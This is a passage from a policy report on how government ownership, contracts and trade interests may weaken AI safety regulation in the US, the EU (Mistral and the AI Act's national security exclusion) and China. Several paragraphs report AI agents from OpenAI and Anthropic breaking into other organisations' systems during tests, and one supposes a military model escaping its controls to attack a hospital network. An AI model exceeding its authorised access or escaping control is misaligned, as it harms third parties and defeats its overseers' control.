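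### What a safety rule would cost a government that owns shares

Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a company worth $852 billion, which is what investors thought OpenAI was worth earlier in 2026. Its share is worth $42.6 billion. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.26 billion on paper. The loss grows with the size of the share and the value of the company:

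| Value of the company | Government's share | Value of that share | Loss if the company's value falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | 5% | $70 billion | $7 billion |
| $852 billion | 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion |

The second row uses the valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, according to CoinGape.

A loss of $4.26 billion could influence a decision about serious harm, even though the federal government spends about that much every five or six hours. If the rule removed a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, it would be worth $10 billion on average, more than twice the government's loss. But politicians would see the share price fall the next morning, and they would never see the disaster that the rule had prevented. Politicians care about such paper gains. Trump told *TIME* that the Intel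 stake had made the government about $60 billion.

Even without owning shares, the government has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes their profits at 21 per cent. If the 79 per cent left for shareholders is worth $852 billion, the government's 21 per cent is worth roughly $226 billion, and the same safety rule would cost it almost $23 billion in future tax. These estimates are probably too high, since companies with large losses and deductions can pay much less than the full rate for years. Even so, a 5 per cent stake might add only modestly to what the government already stands to lose.

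But shares and taxes create different incentives. If a safety rule sends OpenAI's customers to Google, the government can collect the tax from Google instead, but it loses money on its OpenAI shares. Taxes therefore give it a reason to regulate the whole industry lightly, while shares in one company give it a reason to favour that company over its competitors. European governments that owned telephone companies seem to have favoured them through the fees that competitors paid. If every leading developer gave up 5 per cent, as Altman has suggested, the government would have less reason to prefer one of them, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers in which it owned nothing.

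The government's stake in Intel gives it an interest in a higher share price, and unlike an ordinary small shareholder, it can raise the price by dropping a rule. Defenders of the Intel model can point out that the government got no board seat and so doesn't run the company. That answers the fear of political interference, but the government can drop a rule without a seat on the board.

Ownership could also improve regulation. A government with a director on the board might learn about a dangerous model months before release, and with enough votes it could stop the release without going to court. A deal like Intel's would provide neither benefit, because it gave the government a financial stake but no control. The golden share in US Steel is closer to what a safety regulator would want, since it gives the government a veto without a large interest in the company's profits. Even then, outsiders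 would have to trust the government to use its veto, and they might never see the information it received.

Supporters of a public fund want the gains to go to ordinary Americans. Trump said the idea "would make 'em rich", which is a large exaggeration for a 5 per cent stake. Divided among about 340 million people, 5 per cent of OpenAI at $852 billion is about $125 each, and the safety rule would cost each person about $12.50. Few voters would oppose a safety rule over that amount. Under Sanders's plan, each person's share of OpenAI alone would be about $1,250 and the rule would cost them about $125, which might be enough for voters to care.

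### State laws and foreign regulators

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that "curbs states' ability to regulate AI", according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. But a president can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

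These efforts look more like a general preference for light regulation than a favour to particular companies. An override would free every developer from the state rules, including Anthropic, which opposed the ten-year ban and supported SB 53. Trump's stated reasons are also general. He told *TIME* that regulation could put companies out of business and that the Justice Department was enough of a guardrail, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He added, "We're making a lot of money with that industry," so the preference may be partly financial.

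Whatever the motive, a successful override of state AI rules would make oversight of these companies less credible, because state officials have no part in the federal government's dealings with the companies. Trump's order would weaken those officials before Congress had passed federal rules to replace the states' rules.

The administration has been more selective in its pressure on foreign regulators. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Trump threatened tariffs that month over foreign digital taxes and fines, and in August he extended the threat to countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology. These threats protected companies because they were American, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain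 them. But they were mostly about taxes and rules for online platforms, so they are only weak evidence of how the government would react to a foreign safety rule for frontier models.

### Chip sales to China

Until January 2026, Commerce normally refused licences to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. It then began to consider applications case by case if sellers met certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). By May it had approved more than 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked for. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that 272,000 of them were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as allegedly linked to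 the Chinese military.

The government also gets paid when such sales go ahead. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, the chips had to pass through the United States for security checks and a 25 per cent tariff. The tariff would bring in $250 million on sales of $1 billion, while a government with a 5 per cent share of the seller would gain that much only if the company's value rose by $5 billion. Per dollar of sales, the tariff is probably a stronger incentive to approve a licence than any of the smaller ownership proposals would be.

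Even so, the approvals don't establish that Commerce was favouring Nvidia. The new policy also covered a competing chip from AMD, and sellers did not get licences for most of the chips they asked for. Commerce says it followed its published rule. Nvidia says its licences had strict conditions and it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The administration was also negotiating with Beijing over trade, and those talks may have mattered more to it than the income.

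The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is a better comparison. The company is under investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List, an export blacklist, "but Commerce has the pen". Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports that Commerce added the company to the list in late November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

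Bessent had an obvious reason to blame a colleague, and Townhall is a partisan conservative site. But a Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, also said that three of those departments had supported the listing. If so, their officials judged the same company more strictly than Commerce, which promotes Nvidia's exports. This is probably the best available evidence of leniency, although it doesn't show whether Commerce was protecting Nvidia or the trade talks.

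Commerce has also acted against its champions' interests. On 16 November, the day it announced the 33 consortia, it issued a rule restricting chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Goel adds that the rule came during talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so it could have hurt the government in the negotiations as well as in sales. Issuing it counts in Commerce's favour, though the department was under heavy political pressure over Nvidia by then.

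The public knows how many chips Commerce approved because the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the confidential figures. Export law allowed the committee to do so once it had decided that secrecy was against the national interest.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Also on 16 November, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July. AI agents that the company was running in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards.

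The federal government has apparently not brought a comparable case. When *TIME* asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, Trump said the companies "could have penalties that are not going to be acceptable to them". September's voluntary safety agreement sets no penalties for companies that break it, according to a Czech article in Smartmania, *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*.

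The same article relays a story Trump told CBS in November. By his account, somebody reported that the head of a big AI company was doing something wrong with AI, and officials phoned the man and told him to get ready for prison. Trump said the executive then "completely changed everything", but wouldn't name him or explain what he had done. If the story is true, the federal government can be very tough on an AI company. But other developers can't learn from the case what they must not do, and the public can't check whether a company on better terms with the president would have got the same call.

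California owns no shares in OpenAI and isn't marketing the company's models to foreign governments, but it could lose tax revenue if the suit harms the company. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the state relies heavily on income tax from well-paid people, including tax on their gains from shares. This makes the suit better evidence of credibility than one against a company with no presence in the state. However, California's attorney general is elected, and suing a company in an unpopular industry may win votes.

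The suit doesn't prove that the federal government is protecting OpenAI. Federal officials may be investigating quietly, may think no federal law fits the case, or may prefer voluntary agreements for every company.

### Separating favouritism from light regulation

The most useful test for favouritism would compare a company with its rivals before and after the government buys shares in it, because a government that regulates everyone lightly would treat similar companies alike. Suppose that before the purchase, officials require changes to 40 per cent of the safety cases at every company. Afterwards, the figure falls to 30 per cent at the rivals and 10 per cent at the company the government partly owns. Lighter regulation of all companies could explain the fall to 30 per cent, but the further 20 points at the partly owned company would suggest favouritism. With so few developers, though,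 one or two unusual cases could produce a gap of that size.

| Comparison | What would suggest favouritism | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer before and after the government buys shares | Enforcement weakens more than at rivals | The government owns no shares in a frontier developer |
| Export licences for selected consortia and other companies | More approvals for similar buyers, and not only faster ones | The first selections are only weeks old |
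| Responses to similar AI incidents | Only companies on bad terms with officials face penalties | The cases are few, and the one Trump described is anonymous |
| Accepted and rejected consortia | Companies in dispute with the government fail with similar proposals | The rejected proposals and the reasons |

Commerce could fill in most of the second row by publishing how many licences it approves and refuses for the consortia it promotes, and how long each decision takes. It would not need to disclose buyers and quantities, which the figures on chip sales to China included.

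## The EU AI Act's national security exclusion and France's support for Mistral

France's national champion in AI is the Paris company Mistral, but France can't decide by itself how strictly to regulate Mistral's models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives that job to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. This should make favouritism harder than in the United States, where the Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American models. However, France and the other member states helped write the Act, and they excluded their armed forces and intelligence agencies from it.

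### What the exclusion covers

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The same paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both ministries and private contractors.

"Exclusively" applies to the purpose of a system, so the same software can be outside the Act for one user and inside it for another. The Act's introduction deals with mixed cases in a paragraph available as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. Recitals guide courts but create no duties themselves. This one leads to the following results:

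| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company builds a targeting system that only an army uses | No |
| A company sells one facial recognition system to both spies and police | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but the spies' own use stays outside |
| An army adapts a civilian chatbot | Not to the army's use, though the civilian product stays covered |
| Police borrow a military surveillance system for a week | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

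Whether the AI Act covers live facial recognition can depend on what it is used for. According to the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency uses the technology to gather intelligence. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a particular suspect or preventing a specific attack.

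The boundary between national security and police work is hardest to draw in counter-terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as national security, while the Act counts guarding against threats to public security as police work, so an officer scanning a railway station for a bomber could be doing either. The Commission says police work always falls under the Act, but some agencies do both jobs. France's domestic intelligence service, for example, can also investigate crimes. Human rights groups feared police would use the exclusion to get around the Act's bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*.

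The Act does bind governments in their civilian work. A public authority that builds its own tool to predict benefit fraud has the same kind of duties as a company that sells one. The Act also covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. But each member state decides how far its regulators may fine its own public bodies, so a state can exempt them from fines even though the duties still apply. US federal plants similarly escaped pollution fines after the Supreme Court ruled against Ohio.

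### Adapting a commercial model for an army

France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The agreement runs for three years at an undisclosed price. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* lists transcription, translation and document analysis among the likely uses. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that Mistral said it would fine-tune models on defence data and run them on French infrastructure.

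As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and sells access to it across Europe. Like every seller of such models, it must follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation, although many open models are exempt from the documentation duty. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties.

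The developer then fine-tunes a copy on military documents and installs it on the ministry's network. The developer's duties for the commercial model don't change. But the ministry's chatbot is for defence only, so it is outside the Act, even if the ministry uses it for something the Act bans elsewhere.

The status of the fine-tuned copy is less clear. The Act distinguishes a model (the trained network) from a system (the product people use), and the exclusion mentions only systems. Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer might still have to consider the military copy in its risk assessment. The ministry could reply that the Act can't affect its national security powers, and it would probably prevail if the AI Office asked to test the copy.

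If the ministry did the fine-tuning itself, it would be even less likely to take on a developer's duties. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Here that threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, and a fine-tuning run of 10²³ would use a hundredth of that.

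| Stage | Duties under the Act | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the commercial model | All of those above | The AI Office |
| The developer fine-tunes a copy for the ministry | Unchanged for the commercial model, doubtful for the copy | The AI Office for the commercial model only, in practice |
| The ministry uses the copy for defence | None | The ministry, and national auditors, parliament and courts |
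| Police start using the ministry's system | The rules for police AI, including the bans | A national regulator |

France's agreement may not be exclusively military, because it also covers the navy's hydrographic service, which makes charts for civilian ships, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which does civilian energy research as well as weapons work. If their civilian staff used the ministry's system, the Act would apply to that use, but the practical effect would be small because the Act imposes few duties for tasks such as summarising a document.

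A flaw in the commercial model could matter more. Suppose the ministry's copy gets past its controls and breaks into a hospital's network. The commercial version might have the same flaw, and the developer would have to deal with it there. But the developer might never hear of the incident, because the copy runs on the ministry's computers.

The Act can still help an army indirectly, because the army starts from a model that the developer had to test. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes national security exclusions like the Act's as porous at best, since civilian rules shape the products that armed forces buy. Fine-tuning can undo part of this benefit, as with the Pentagon's modified models. In both France and the United States, the defence ministry that wants the changes is the main judge of whether they are safe.

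### How the exclusion got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. Member states added defence and national security to the exclusion when they agreed their own position, which European Sources Online dates to 6 December 2022. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in 2025 that internal records of the negotiations showed France leading the push for the wider exclusion. Mistral can't have been France's reason, since its founders started the company only in April 2023.

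The European Parliament had not asked for a national security exclusion, but member states largely secured the one they wanted in the final negotiations. They did not define its terms. In 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had asked whether the military exclusion would cover peacekeeping or helping another country fight terrorism (ECNL, 2022). The addition of "defence or national security" makes it more likely that such work is excluded, but the final text doesn't settle the question.

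The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and under the EU treaty national security remains each state's sole responsibility. Recital 24 adds that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

Governments also have secrets to protect. If Commission staff could inspect a French targeting system, more people could leak its weaknesses. Defenders of the exclusion can add that national courts and parliaments still oversee the armed forces, and that the European Court of Human Rights can rule on secret surveillance.

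The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a state can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case was about Britain making phone companies hand over bulk data to its intelligence agencies. The AI Act's national security exclusion also covers private companies' work for such agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the ruling. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, concludes that the exclusion conflicts with the court's earlier decisions and that a future ruling could narrow it.

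Secrecy also doesn't rule out outside inspection, which France already allows for parts of its nuclear weapons research. National courts are a real check, but somebody has to bring a case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know about it. The treaty is a good reason not to have the Commission inspect armies, but it would not have stopped member states from promising to test military AI and to have security-cleared national inspectors check the results.

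The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention in May 2024 with a similar gap. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition. The condition adds little in practice, because it mostly repeats obligations that countries already have and the convention gives no court the power to enforce it.

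### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

Mistral mattered more in a later dispute over what the Act should require of foundation models, now called general-purpose models. By early November 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and a meeting on 10 November broke down. In a joint paper that month, the three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish descriptions of their models and face no penalties at first.

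Press reports, notably by Euractiv, attributed much of this resistance to Mistral and a German developer, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he argued publicly against strict rules. Both companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. This was reasonable for some risks, since the same model can write birthday cards and sort job applications, and only the sorting needs close supervision. But a model that is good at finding software flaws brings that ability into every product built on it.

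These connections show that the companies had access to ministers, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Italy took the same position without a comparable developer, and some German ministers were already wary of regulating models. The companies probably strengthened a view that already appealed to the governments because of their fear of falling further behind the United States.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and the three governments got only part of what they wanted:

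| Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance |
| Public descriptions of models | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data |
| No penalties at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only a year after the duties began |
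| Rules for uses, not models | Rules for both |

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations also helped Mistral at first. When the negotiators agreed on it, the Commission thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. President Macron still complained within days that Europe was regulating too strictly, and France did not accept the text until February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because Mistral's supporters had presented it as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

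### Mistral and the French state since then

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has been a shareholder since Mistral's first funding round in 2023, but private investors led the big rounds. The largest investment was €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in 2025, for about 11 per cent of the company. Mistral had raised about €3.7 billion by July 2026, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026).

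The French government's interest in Mistral is probably more political than financial. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) says Macron made the company the standard-bearer of French innovation. In February 2025 he urged television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. A safety ruling against Mistral would therefore embarrass the president even if it cost Bpifrance little.

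The armed forces ministry depends on Mistral less than the Pentagon once depended on Claude. It already had its own AI platform, which runs open models on military computers and had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025, LeMagIT reports. The ministry's experts built it partly to avoid the cost and delay of using contractors. If Mistral refused a military use, the ministry could fall back on this platform, though it might not be as good.

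In October 2026 France failed to win EU funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. The project looked too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), even though the bidders included companies from several countries. Brussels can evidently turn down a French champion, but this decision was about allocating money, so it is weak evidence of how Brussels would handle a safety violation.

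Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, as have Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused. Mistral signed even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had put his name to an open letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The AI Office still has to check whether the signatories comply with the code.

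### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself if the documents are not enough, and then order changes or take the model off the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Office is meant to escalate through these powers in order. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

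The Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some concerned safety and security, and in others the Office asked companies why they had not published summaries of their training data.

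The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to the Swiss news article *KI-Angriffe*. Both American companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. The Commission later asked them how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

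Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale complicates the case, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

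Four months is too short to judge the Office, but it has moved quickly for a new regulator. It may struggle to check what companies tell it. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises how the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used. A developer that understated this figure could avoid the systemic-risk duties until someone noticed.

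The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as policing, hiring and border control moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up compliance bodies. Governments therefore helped to cause a postponement that also gave their own police forces more time to comply.

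The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so Mistral got no extra time to meet them. The amendments also gave the AI Office a bigger role in supervising products that companies build on their own models.

### The conflict of interest at EU level

Enforcement in Brussels removes part of France's conflict of interest. A French minister can't order the AI Office to drop a case, and the Commission wouldn't share Bpifrance's losses if a fine hurt Mistral. Similarly, prices in European telephone markets favoured state-owned companies less when the regulator was more independent.

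But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the Commission also wants Europeans to use more European AI. According to Uuk, the AI Office reported on both its enforcement and its "innovation work" at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum in November 2026. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to both promote and regulate an industry, but unlike the European Commission, it had a weapons programme to protect. The European Commission may want Mistral to succeed almost as much as France does, because Europe has few other developers near the frontier.

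Member states also keep considerable power over the law itself. Blocking a law in the Council, where governments vote, normally takes at least four states that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent between them, so in 2023 they needed only one ally to stop the whole Act, which helps explain why negotiators took their paper so seriously. A government that can't influence a case against its champion therefore has a strong reason to weaken the rules beforehand.

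The effort to protect national developers thus moved largely into law-making, where it partly failed because the Parliament insisted on binding duties and France had to accept them. Every government gained from the national security exclusion, so none had much reason to oppose it. The bargaining took place in private, though the public can read the result in the Act.

The AI Office's treatment of American companies is only partial evidence of its credibility, because acting against a company like OpenAI would not hurt a European champion. It could still hurt Europe. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fining Mistral would be a better test, if Mistral broke the rules. There is no public sign that it has, and the Commission hasn't said whether Mistral was one of the European companies that received a request.

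The July amendments require the AI Office to publish its decisions against the AI products it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Office could publish the same details for its requests about models, along with how long each company took to answer and whether the Office then tested the model itself. Outsiders could then compare how the Office treats Mistral and its American and Chinese competitors without waiting for a fine.

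## China and the United Arab Emirates as investors, customers and regulators

China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have much less separation between supporting AI companies and overseeing them than France, whose ministers can't tell the EU's AI Office how to treat Mistral. China's main internet regulator controls a fund that holds shares in companies it regulates. In the UAE, the national security adviser chairs both G42, the country's main AI company, and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

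### The Chinese state's three roles

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that the Chinese state influences private AI developers as an investor, a regulator and a customer, and seldom needs to own them. They think the many accounts that treat these companies as arms of the state are too simple.

From 2017 to 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 companies as AI national champions, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and Huawei. By late 2024 the state's average stake in the 15 was 6.17 per cent, and it had no stake in ten of them. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, raises the average a lot because the state holds 41.6 per cent of it.

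These figures understate the state's influence, because they generally cover only the listed parent company. State bodies can hold golden shares, often about 1 per cent of a subsidiary, with a veto over decisions such as investments and senior appointments. The China Internet Investment Fund has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, although both groups count as having no state ownership. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls this fund, is also the lead regulator of generative AI. A regulator with a seat on a company's board may learn of problems early, but if it punishes the company, it has to explain why its own director didn't prevent them.

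Companies also influence the state. Baidu makes driverless cars, and its chief executive, Robin Li, has sat on China's top political advisory body, where he proposed policies in 2022 to speed up the commercial use of such cars.

China's local governments do much of the regulating. Their officials are promoted partly for economic growth, so cities compete for AI companies with subsidies and sometimes loose enforcement. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for their accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes technology companies as co-regulators alongside central and local authorities, and argues that they exploit differences between jurisdictions in both China and the United States.

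The Chinese state can be a strict customer. Yitu, one of the 15 champions, sold a facial recognition system to the Shanghai railway police. The contract required Yitu to hand over the source code, keep no copy and delete the government's data. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province set a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if the company kept data after the project ended.

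Cheng and Lim use these contracts to argue against some economists' view that Chinese companies improve their commercial products with data from police work. Two contracts are weak evidence, and Cheng and Lim accept that companies may have informal arrangements. The terms protect the state's data from the company, but they do not protect passengers whose faces the police scan. The customer restricts the supplier in these contracts, unlike in Anthropic's case, where the supplier tried to restrict what its government customer did.

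### How the rules changed with the economy

A 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, divides Chinese AI policy into four periods. It argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and can bear the consequences, and loosen it when they feel they are falling behind.

| Period | Conditions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year, while China tries to catch up with the US | Heavy investment and few rules |
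| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth rebounds to 8.4% in 2021, and leaders are confident in Chinese AI | A campaign against large platforms, and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth falls to 3.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT shows that China is behind | Softer rules for generative AI, and a delay to a general AI law |
| From early 2025 | DeepSeek succeeds, but the economy is weak | Labels for AI-generated content and closer control of DeepSeek, along with a push to use AI everywhere |

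In the second period, officials halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in the United States.

The third period shows most clearly how economic trouble can change a rule. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which no developer of a large model could do. Scholars criticised the draft publicly, and companies, notably Baidu, lobbied against it more quietly. By June, youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent. The final version, published in July, only required developers to take effective measures to improve these qualities. The state's economic planning commission was its second signatory, after the CAC, which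 suggests that officials responsible for growth had gained influence over the rules.

The theory is based on only four periods, and an analyst who already knows what happened can usually find a pattern in so few. The pandemic and President Xi Jinping's political aims also shaped the campaign against the platforms. Since 2025, confidence and growth have moved in opposite directions, so the theory no longer gives a clear prediction.

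If the theory is broadly right, though, it undermines regulatory credibility. The government that broke its promise to halt a failing AI project did so because it would lose 8 by halting and avoid harm that it valued at only 5. In a boom, when it felt well ahead of its rivals, it might lose only 4 by halting, and would keep its promise. It would then break its promise when it was behind in a race, which is also when its developers would be most tempted to cut corners.

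### What the 2023 measures cover

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. An earlier draft had also covered services that reached the public indirectly, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

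Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. They also have duties similar to those in Europe, such as preventing discrimination, protecting privacy and labelling generated images. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

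The Chinese measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list of exempt bodies doesn't mention the army, the police or government ministries, but a system that only soldiers or officials use appears to fall outside the measures anyway, because it isn't offered to the public. The EU's AI Act instead excludes systems according to their purpose.

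The Chinese exclusion therefore also covers a company's own unreleased models. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into another company during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, laws against hacking could apply, but the 2023 measures would give the CAC little basis to act until the company offered the system to the public.

The seven agencies that issued the measures included the science ministry, which chose the champions, and the Ministry of Public Security, which is responsible for the police. Officials who promote, buy and regulate AI thus wrote the rules together, and the rules do not cover the state's internal systems.

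### What is known about DeepSeek's ties to the state

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that makes some of China's best models, was not among the 15 champions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned nearly 90 per cent of it until it first took outside money in June 2026. Its reported ties to the state rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Reported tie | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI fund owns shares with voting rights | Several news reports, from unnamed people who knew the deal | Fairly strong |
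| State-backed investors joined a larger round in autumn 2026 | Two news organisations, one of which obtained details of the round | Fairly strong, but the size of their stakes is unclear |
| Provincial officials screen its investors, and some staff have given up their passports | Press reports from 2025 | Moderate |
| It helps Chinese military and intelligence operations | One unnamed US official | Weak |

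The state fund invested about $150 million of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A month earlier, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) had described the fund as the expected lead investor. At a valuation of just over $50 billion, $150 million would buy about 0.3 per cent of the company. Most other outside investors invested through a partnership that Liang manages, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that only the state fund kept voting rights.

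The state can't outvote Liang with so small a stake, but it has a formal place among the shareholders. Its share probably grew in the autumn, when DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reports that many of the investors had state backing, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says they included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The reported controls on DeepSeek's investors and staff are probably more important than these shareholdings. They date from 2025, before the fund had invested anything, so the state evidently didn't need shares to impose them.

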